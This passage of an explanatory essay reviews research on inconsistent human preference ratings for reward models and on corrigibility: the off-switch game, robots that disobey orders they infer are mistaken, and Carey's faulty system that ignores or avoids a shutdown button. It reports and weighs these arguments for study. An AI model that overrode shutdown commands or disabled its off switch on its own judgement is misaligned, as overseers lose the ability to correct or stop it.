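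The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when the simulation drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 requests when it drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure appears to be the sum of the two, although no developer would apply both filters at once.

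Changing one verdict in nine is still a large effect, but PluriHarms is unusually sensitive to who the raters are. Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of its requests to fall near the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in the raters can reverse a majority. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. The raters they would remove are more permissive on average, so filtering might correct a bias or exclude a point of view.

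### A weak preference or none

A defender of current practice can reply that the softmax rule already allows for inconsistency. On this view, someone who picks response A over response B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, worth 1.1 units of utility at β = 1, and the reward model should learn it. Economists' random-utility models support this reading.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept it for many constructed preferences. A rater may value both tact and directness and weigh them differently on different days, so the 75% reflects something real about that person. But they object that other processes can produce the same figure. Suppose a rater with no preference always picks the response on the left, and A is on the left in three comparisons out of four. The rater picks A 75% of the time, and the softmax rule gives the same gap of 1.1. Randomising the order would bring the figure down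 to 50%. Wording is harder to randomise, because someone first has to write versions that mean the same thing.

Repeating the question helps less than one might expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better."

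If we ignore ties, two different accounts predict that two ratings will match 68% of the time. Everyone might have a moderate preference in every comparison and follow it 80% of the time. Or people might have a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the rest. A third rating wouldn't help, since both accounts predict three matching answers 52% of the time. With four ratings the predictions differ, at 41% and 44%, but it would take roughly a thousand comparisons to detect the difference. This explains why Ghafouri and colleagues instead judge whether the content could support a preference at all.

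Defenders can also propose a richer noise model, with a separate β for each rater and extra terms for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four kinds of response call for different treatment, and that a single noise distribution would hide this. But a richer model could include a term for screen position or for a share of answers chosen at random, much like the economists' tremble. The greater obstacle is that in most of the widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same response twice, so even a model with the right terms would have little data for estimating them.

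### Disagreement between raters and inconsistency within one

Suppose ten people each compare two responses, A and B, and the votes split five to five. Five may firmly prefer A and five B, or all ten may be guessing. The reward model gives the responses equal scores in both cases. If everyone votes again, people with firm preferences will repeat their answers, while about half of those who were guessing will switch.

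Developers often measure the quality of ratings by how often raters agree with each other, but both differing preferences and inconsistency lower that rate. Two people with identical preferences who each follow them 80% of the time will agree only 68% of the time. *MindTailor* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people agreed on about 81% of comparisons when ties were left out. People with identical preferences would agree that often if each followed them 89% of the time. Unless a developer knows how often raters give the same answer when asked again, they can't tell whether the 19% disagreement reflects any difference in values.

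To better measure raters' inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who answers at random, but the resulting estimate of a rater's consistency has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

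When raters disagree, the developer has to decide whose preferences the system should follow. The developer might train separate reward models, adapt one to each user, or choose a rule for combining views. Averaging is one such rule, but the resulting compromise may suit neither side. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing disagreements caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, and recording and analysing those that come from personal beliefs.

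Some disagreement between raters comes from how the instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The raters had confirmed that both versions described the same task. Adapting a model to each rater would be a mistake here, because it would treat different readings of the guidelines as different values.

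The PluriHarms ratings contain some real disagreement. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of toxic behaviour online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These and other traits explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits included. Features of the requests explained 27%. Adapting AI systems to individual raters also improved predictions of their ratings, which would be hard to explain if everyone were guessing. But nobody rated the same request twice, so it's impossible to tell from the data how much of the remaining variation comes from raters being inconsistent.

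### Filtering out noise or people

Many methods for cleaning up ratings look for people who disagree with the majority. *NUTMEG* (2025) points out that models of rater competence treat consensus as correct, so they can discard valid minority views, such as those of the only coffee drinker in an office.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, meaning careless or dishonest raters. One contained judgements of harmful language from 123 people, 19 of them spammers. The other was an opinion survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers. The methods often removed honest people who disagreed and kept the spammers. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. When they removed more, the average rating moved away from the honest raters' average.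 On the opinion survey, no method classified people more accurately than treating everyone as honest.

The methods failed partly because they expected spammers to answer at random. Most real spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer to every question. Someone who always answers "No" can agree with the majority quite often.

Repeating questions protects dissenters better, since a person with unusual but stable views will pass. A person who always answers "No" will also pass, so a developer has to include questions whose obvious answers differ to catch them. Neither check justifies removing half the raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues did in their simulation.

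### Are 39% of the labels wrong?

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of the labels in five public datasets are suspect. They estimate 39% for HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons released by Anthropic.

| Dataset | Labels flagged |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 39.0% |
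| SHP | 47.8% |

They used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different one. A flag therefore means the label is surprising given the other labels. Nobody checked whether the rater had made a mistake.

Pan and colleagues probably inflate the figure for HH-RLHF by labeling responses one at a time. Their count of 321,600 responses matches 160,800 comparisons split into winners and losers. A good response that lost to a better one would then be labeled a loser. A classifier that sees only this response would predict that it won, and Cleanlab could flag the label even though the rater chose correctly.

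This effect can make ratings look very noisy even when they contain no errors. Suppose developers pair responses at random from a wide range of quality, and raters always choose the better one. A response better than 70% of the others will win 70% of its comparisons. The best possible classifier predicts a win for every response in the top half and a loss for the rest, and it still disagrees with 25% of the labels. If both responses in each pair are about equally good, the figure approaches 50%. Cleanlab flags only confident disagreements, so these percentages are not predictions of its results.

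The table fits this explanation. HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons, while the three datasets with few flags have a separate score for each response. Having few flags doesn't prove that a dataset's ratings are good either, because a classifier trained on ratings with a bias that most raters share will learn the bias and flag ratings from people who avoided it.

Pan and colleagues' training method discards the labels that fit worst with those of similar responses, and uses Cleanlab's estimate to decide how many to discard. Applied to HH-RLHF, it would discard 39% of the labels, many of them probably correct.

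### Lowering β for judgements that look biased

Horter and colleagues keep every comparison but give less influence to those that look biased. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias affected the rater's choice, and each comparison then gets its own rationality parameter:

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. With these values, a choice with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.047.

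Suppose three raters pick a biased answer and one picks the correct answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the reward model scores the biased answer 1.1 higher. If the judge assigns D = 0.5 to the three biased choices and D = 0.2 to the correct one, the correct answer scores about 2.5 higher. Lowering β equally for all four raters would instead have widened the biased answer's lead.

For the same reason, the judge has to assess the rater's choice as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues had the judge assess only how likely the situation was to provoke bias, all the answers to a tricky question lost influence together, and the trained model answered correctly 9% of the time. When the judge assessed the chosen answer, the model answered correctly 55% of the time.

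They tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. BRU has 205 questions covering 8 biases, and the part of CogBias they used has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. No people rated anything in these experiments. The researchers paired a correct answer with a biased one and generated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a small language model, Mistral-7B.

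| Share of correct answers | BRU | CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a fixed β | 9–10% | about 2% |
| Trained with β adjusted for each choice | 49% | 68% |

The model had answered 42% of the CogBias questions correctly before this training, so the adjusted method improved it even though most of the labels were wrong. The 8-point improvement over the untrained model on BRU was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

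The results depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. On CogBias, the judge identified the more biased answer 82% of the time. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, adjusting β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for those.

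Such a correction needs an answer key, which most ratings of language models lack. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, some responses drew on personal details about the user and others did not. When people much preferred one response, an AI judge correctly predicted which one only 60% of the time. It also chose the personalised responses more often than the users did. A judge like that could mistake a dislike of personalised responses for a bias and reduce the influence of that dislike on the reward model.

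*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found across 14 studies that AI judges also tend to agree less with people on questions where people agree less with each other. On such questions, a developer has no clear standard for checking the judge. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, and defend their method by saying it reinterprets people's choices only where psychologists have long documented irrational ones. That defence works for the Linda problem, which has a right answer, but gives little guidance about tone or tact.

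### From ratings to trained models

Horter and colleagues' fixed-β results also show how training can magnify a bias. A quarter of the CogBias labels favoured the correct answer, but the trained model gave that answer only about 2% of the time. When the labels were evenly split, it gave the correct answer 48% of the time. Because three-quarters of the CogBias labels favoured the biased answer, the reward model scored it higher, and the language model learned to choose whichever answer scored higher. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, similarly shows in theory that training on human feedback can amplify errors in the learned reward.

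Random errors seem to do less damage. Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful responses, and compared ordinary reward models with ones trained using their filtering method. They then used the reward models to train two language models and tested these on harmful requests. Another AI system judged whether each reply was safe.

| Share of safe replies | Ordinary reward model | With suspect labels filtered out |
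|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench test | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FFT test | 21.7% | 26.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B, HarmBench test | 95.3% | 96.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, FFT test | 78.4% | 82.0% |

Filtering improved safety by 1 to 5 points. The researchers did not report results for a language model trained with the original labels, so the full effect of the flipped labels is unknown. Both experiments used artificial errors and small models. To measure the effect of real raters' errors, someone would have to collect repeated ratings from the same people, train one model on all the ratings and another on only the consistent ones, and ask those people which model they prefer.

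## Acting on utilities that may be wrong

A reward model usually gives each response a single score, with no indication of how uncertain that score is. A system that tracks its uncertainty can use it to decide whether to act on what it has inferred, hold back or ask. That decision depends on the error model, which determines how sure the system is.

Suppose the observer first thought the woman at the drinks machine was 80% likely to prefer tea, but she has now pressed "coffee" three times. A model that leaves out slips gives a 99% probability that she prefers coffee, while a model that assumes 20% slips gives 83%. The right drink has a value of 1 to her and the wrong one −1, and asking her subtracts 0.1 because it delays her. If she answers correctly, asking has a value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Serving coffee at once has an expected value equal to the probability that she wants coffee minus the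 probability that she wants tea.

| Machine | Probability that she prefers coffee | Value of serving coffee | Value of asking | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores slips | 99% | 0.98 | 0.90 | Serves coffee |
| Assumes 20% slips | 83% | 0.66 | 0.90 | Asks |

Asking is the better option until the machine is 95% sure. The machine that ignores slips reaches that point after three presses, while the machine that accounts for them needs five. If people slip 20% of the time, serving coffee after three presses scores 0.24 lower on average than asking. The first machine stops asking too early because its error model is wrong, and nothing in its calculation reveals the mistake.

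A question helps only if people answer it more reliably than they press the buttons. Suppose the woman answers with the same two buttons and again hits the wrong one 20% of the time. If she answers "tea," the machine that allows for slips still assigns a 55% probability to her wanting coffee. It would serve coffee whatever she answered, so it has no reason to ask. A question that lowers utility by 0.1 is worth asking only if fewer than about 12% of answers are wrong.

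### Why uncertainty can make a system defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, develop this reasoning into a general argument about systems that people can switch off. A robot has a plan that would give a person utility U, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it. The argument has four premises:

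1. The robot's only aim is to maximise the person's utility.
2. As far as the robot knows, the plan could help or harm, so U could be positive or negative.
3. The person knows which it is, and stops the robot only if the plan is harmful.
4. The robot treats the person's decision as evidence about U.

If the person lets the plan go ahead, it must be good, and if the person stops it, the robot avoids doing harm. Waiting is therefore better than either acting or switching off. This depends on the robot treating the person's decision as evidence about the plan, because a robot that regarded the decision as random would gain nothing by waiting for it.

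In the drinks example, the machine plans to serve coffee, and if the customer stops it, no drink is served. For the machine that allows for slips, waiting for the customer's decision is worth 0.83, compared with 0.66 for serving at once. For the machine that ignores slips, the values are 0.99 and 0.98. The gain from waiting equals the probability that coffee is the wrong drink, so a confident machine gains little by waiting, and even a small delay can cancel that gain.

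People also make mistakes when they decide whether to stop a machine. If the customer makes the wrong decision with probability e, the value of waiting is the probability that she wants coffee minus e, so the machine should wait only if e is smaller than its own chance of being wrong. The machine that allows for slips would defer to anyone who errs less than 17% of the time, but the machine that ignores slips would defer only to people who err less than 1% of the time.

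For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version:

gain from waiting = variance of U × responsiveness − |average U| × P(the person overrides the robot's best guess)

Responsiveness measures how much more likely the person is to allow the plan as U rises. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain about U and the person's decisions depend closely on U. In the paper's example, a car taking a toddler to preschool has no uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

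Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more options to choose from. They also assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

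Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach a similar result for a robot that learns from a person's choices, for instance between risottos with different amounts of butter. The person sometimes can't tell two similar recipes apart and picks one at random. They show that uncertainty about the person's utility is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone, but the toddler example shows that it isn't sufficient.

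### When the truth lies outside the model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that infers what the person wants and acts on that. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, an ideal version of the second robot does better. It obeys every order only if the person never errs. As it learns more, it obeys only the orders that are best for the person. For example, a self-driving car should ignore a child who switches it to manual by accident.

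This result assumes that the robot's model is correct. Suppose a drinks machine sells small, medium and large coffees, and assumes that each customer prefers either bigger cups or smaller ones. Under that model nobody would like a medium best, so the machine treats every order for one as a mistake and serves a large or a small. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind can't follow an order unless some reward in its model would make that order the best choice.

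In their simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, and the person cared about ten features of those actions. A robot that was missing some of these features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always followed orders. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but eventually did as well as a robot with the right ones. Omitting a feature that people care about is therefore much more dangerous than including an irrelevant one.

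Assuming the wrong noise level can also change the actions of a robot that combines the orders with a prior, though not those of a robot that acts on the single reward that best fits the orders. In the drinks example, assuming β = 0.5 instead of 1 would lower the probability after three presses from 99% to 83%, even without slips.

The error model also affects how a system interprets protests. Suppose the machine that ignores slips starts to pour coffee and the customer presses "stop." With β = 1, its model predicts that people will press "stop" 27% of the time even when they want the drink, so it still assigns a 97% probability to her wanting coffee. If it treats each press as a separate decision, she has to press "stop" five times in total before it assigns a higher probability to tea.

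*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can stop a system from deferring to people at all. In its example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct and gives orders accordingly. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, which makes the system calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person orders. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the system's expected value by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative and people are better off without the system.

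Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the faulty system values shutting down at 0. It is uncertain about the person's utility, as the argument for deference requires, but every possibility it considers favours the risky action, and no evidence can lead it to a possibility that its model excludes.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the objection to the idea of a utility function. A system may allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has but still assume that the person has one. If a customer has no settled preference between tea and coffee, a machine whose only hypotheses are "prefers tea" and "prefers coffee" will eventually assign a high probability to one of them by chance.

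### Replies to the objection

Milli and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to give the robot a richer model than it seems to need. The other is a trial period in which the robot follows every order, but checks whether it would have obeyed each one if that order were its only evidence. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep following orders. A robot with a ten-order trial did better than one without a trial when its model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

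Carey points out that the check relies on other parts of the system working. Suppose a machine records orders for coffee and decaf as the same drink and always pours ordinary coffee. It predicts every order correctly, passes the trial and then gives ordinary coffee to people who want decaf. If it also recorded "shut down" and another command as the same command, it could ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

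Carey proposes a small, separate shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. In the example with the sign error, people could then order the safe action and shut the system down if it did something else. They would get a utility of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty system that could avoid the shutdown button would do so. Rewarding it for shutting down would make it shut down even when it was working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it expected to lose by shutting down would work only if avoiding the button left it worse off, and would fail if avoiding the button brought even a tiny gain.

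*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a goal in its own right, so a system's deference doesn't depend on its uncertainty about what people want. The paper also proves that deference and benefit are independent. For example, a drinks machine could always stop when told to but make bad coffee, or make good coffee but fail to stop when told to.

Another reply states the conditions under which uncertainty does lead to obedience. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system designed to learn and serve a person's goals will respect shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what the person has observed. These are strong assumptions, since people often want an off switch because they have noticed something the system missed.

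The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a dispute over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey argues. The answer may differ for ordinary orders and shutdown commands. If someone orders the wrong drink by mistake, a machine that ignores the order can do some good, and it does little harm if it has misjudged. But people need a shutdown command most when the system's judgement has failed, so it makes little sense for obedience to depend on that judgement. Milli and colleagues also recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

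A designer could handle the toddler's case by deciding in advance that adults can stop the car and toddlers can't, so the system wouldn't have to judge each command for itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for this by defining the problem relative to particular circumstances, since people may want different shutdown behaviour in different situations.

### Helping before the goal is clear

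In shared control, a person and a computer program move the same device together. The program infers the person's goal from a partial movement and decides how much to help:

movement = (1 − γ) × the person's input + γ × the program's input

The person has full control when γ is 0, and the program has full control when γ is 1. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) built BRACE, which adjusts γ according to the probability it assigns to each possible goal and how close the obstacles are. They calibrated its goal inference on 1,968 recorded cursor movements and tested it on another 194. It identified the right goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three-quarters.

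BRACE helps little while the goal is unclear. In a study with 12 people, the level of help, γ, averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as confidence in the goal grew. Participants reached the target in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, 86.8% when they set the level of help themselves, and 72.1% without help. They took 3.3 seconds with BRACE and 8.4 seconds without help. A few participants still preferred to steer alone.

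These human participants made real errors, but they had clear targets. BRACE assumes that a person steers towards the goal with random deviations, so someone who reached confidently for the wrong glass would get more and more help in picking it up.

A system also needs to keep the probabilities it assigns to different preferences, not just its best guess. The drinks machine that allows for slips asks the customer because there is a 17% chance that they want tea. If it stored only "coffee," it would serve coffee without asking, like the machine that ignores slips, even though its error model was right.

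Farhadi and colleagues argue that using all of the system's beliefs about the goal works better than acting on the most likely goal. This must be true on average if the beliefs are correct and the system plans well, but their evidence doesn't show how large the benefit is. The formula they prove measures the loss from not knowing the goal. In their experiment, replacing BRACE's beliefs with equal probabilities for every goal reduced success by 7.4% and increased completion time by 26.9%. This shows that the beliefs were useful, but it doesn't compare using all of them with acting on the most likely goal.

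In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare a method that keeps only the best-fitting goal with their own, which keeps the full range of possible goals. When another car has just entered an intersection, the best-fit method may conclude that it will go straight, while theirs can stay ready for a sudden left turn. They report that their method led to safer decisions without making driving less efficient, and that images helped when the car's movement was uninformative. Their model assumes that each driver makes the best possible response to the others, so it does not account for a driver who intends to go straight but drifts left.

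Systems can also represent uncertainty over very large sets of goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helped effectively in Minecraft when there were more than 10^400 possible goals.

### People who signal and robots that wait

Watching someone work may not reveal their goal in time, even if they make no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked and two remain. There are two possible goal shapes. The side shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the mixed shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

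Suppose the person wants the side shape and places a block at the side. Someone who wanted the mixed shape would do the same half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the side shape was b, Bayes' rule raises it to at most

2b ÷ (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the robot's belief rises only to 0.33, so it puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, that also spoils the side shape. Whenever b is below one-third, the person can't get the side shape, and assuming the person is more rational doesn't help.

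The ceiling disappears if the robot assumes that people choose their actions to be informative. Someone who wanted the mixed shape could make that clear by placing a block on top, and would lose nothing by doing so. A block at the side therefore signals the side shape, and the robot's belief in it approaches certainty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this way of cooperating is optimal when every goal has its own signal and people lose nothing by signalling.

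Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's proof takes the limit in which people make no errors, and they tested the method only in calculations for this block task. The method could do harm if people don't signal. With b = 0.2, a robot that ignores signals builds the wrong shape 20% of the time. If people who want the mixed shape still start at the side half the time, a robot that expects signals builds the wrong shape 40% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that a robot that expects signals gives people more control over the outcome. That is true once people know how the robot interprets their actions.

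A robot can also steer the task towards choices that reveal the person's goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) simulated a person and a robot taking turns to prepare one of 30 meals. While the goal was unclear, the robot favoured steps that suited many recipes, such as fetching a spoon. This left the person to make the choice that revealed the meal, such as putting kale in a pan for stew or in a bowl for salad.

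A meal took 18.7 steps on average, and this robot added only 0.7. A robot that acted to gain as much information as possible added 7.0, and one that updated its beliefs without steering the person added 11.0. A robot that considered only how many recipes a step suited took unnecessary steps, so avoiding commitment wasn't enough on its own. The simulated people always followed a correct recipe and never changed their minds. In two trials with a real robot, one of the researchers played the human cook. The results therefore don't show what would happen if someone made a mistake, such as putting kale in the wrong container.

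### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | What it costs | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Time and attention | Slips, misread labels, changes of mind | Mistakes that people repeat in their answers |
| Reversible actions | Delay, and the cost of undoing them | Mistakes that people notice in time | Unnoticed mistakes and permanent harm |
| Several error models at once | More computation and more questions | Overconfidence from relying on one wrong model | Errors that none of the models include |
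| Limits on optimisation | Lost benefits when the inference is right | Utilities that are wrong far from observed behaviour | Mistakes within the limits |

Considering several error models can restore a machine's reason to ask. Suppose a drinks machine starts by giving equal probability to the model without slips and the model with 20% slips. After three presses of "coffee," it calculates a 92% probability that the woman prefers coffee. This is below the 95% threshold, so it asks her.

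Both models could still be wrong. If the machine also allows a 10% chance that she has swapped the labels in her mind, the probability falls to 61%. Further presses can't raise it much, and over a long record of "coffee" it falls towards 53%, because a tea drinker who has misread the labels would produce the same record. A spoken question, such as "Would you like coffee?", could settle this. A machine that allows for many kinds of error will need to ask more often, but it can store the answers.

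When one person supervises many decisions, asking them questions takes up much of their limited attention. *The Oversight Game* therefore treats how to use that attention as a separate problem from inferring what people want. Ghose and colleagues note that questions also burden the person, and that talking isn't always possible.

Acting can be better than asking when the action is reversible. If swapping a wrong drink lowers utility by 0.3, and the machine estimates an 83% chance that the customer wants coffee, serving coffee is worth 0.95 on average, compared with 0.9 for asking. The swap would also help someone who misread the labels, since she would taste the mistake. But it would come too late for the customer who is allergic to the milk, so the machine should ask him first. It can heat the water while it waits for his answer, because both drinks need hot water.

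Limits on optimisation are most useful when a system could do something it has never seen the person choose. Suppose a customer has taken either no sugar or one spoonful, and usually takes one. If her inferred utility always increases with sugar, the system would give her as much as the cup could hold. If the system can serve only amounts she has chosen before, the worst it can do is add one unwanted spoonful, but she will never discover whether she would enjoy two.

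In shared control, keeping γ below 1 has a similar effect, because the person can still steer against a wrong inference. Farhadi and colleagues paired BRACE with a program whose movements they had deliberately impaired. The program succeeded 63.1% of the time alone, and the combined system succeeded 90.5% of the time. However, they did not impair the program's inference about the goal. To test protection against a wrong inference, researchers would have to make the system confident of the wrong target and measure how often people could still reach the right one.
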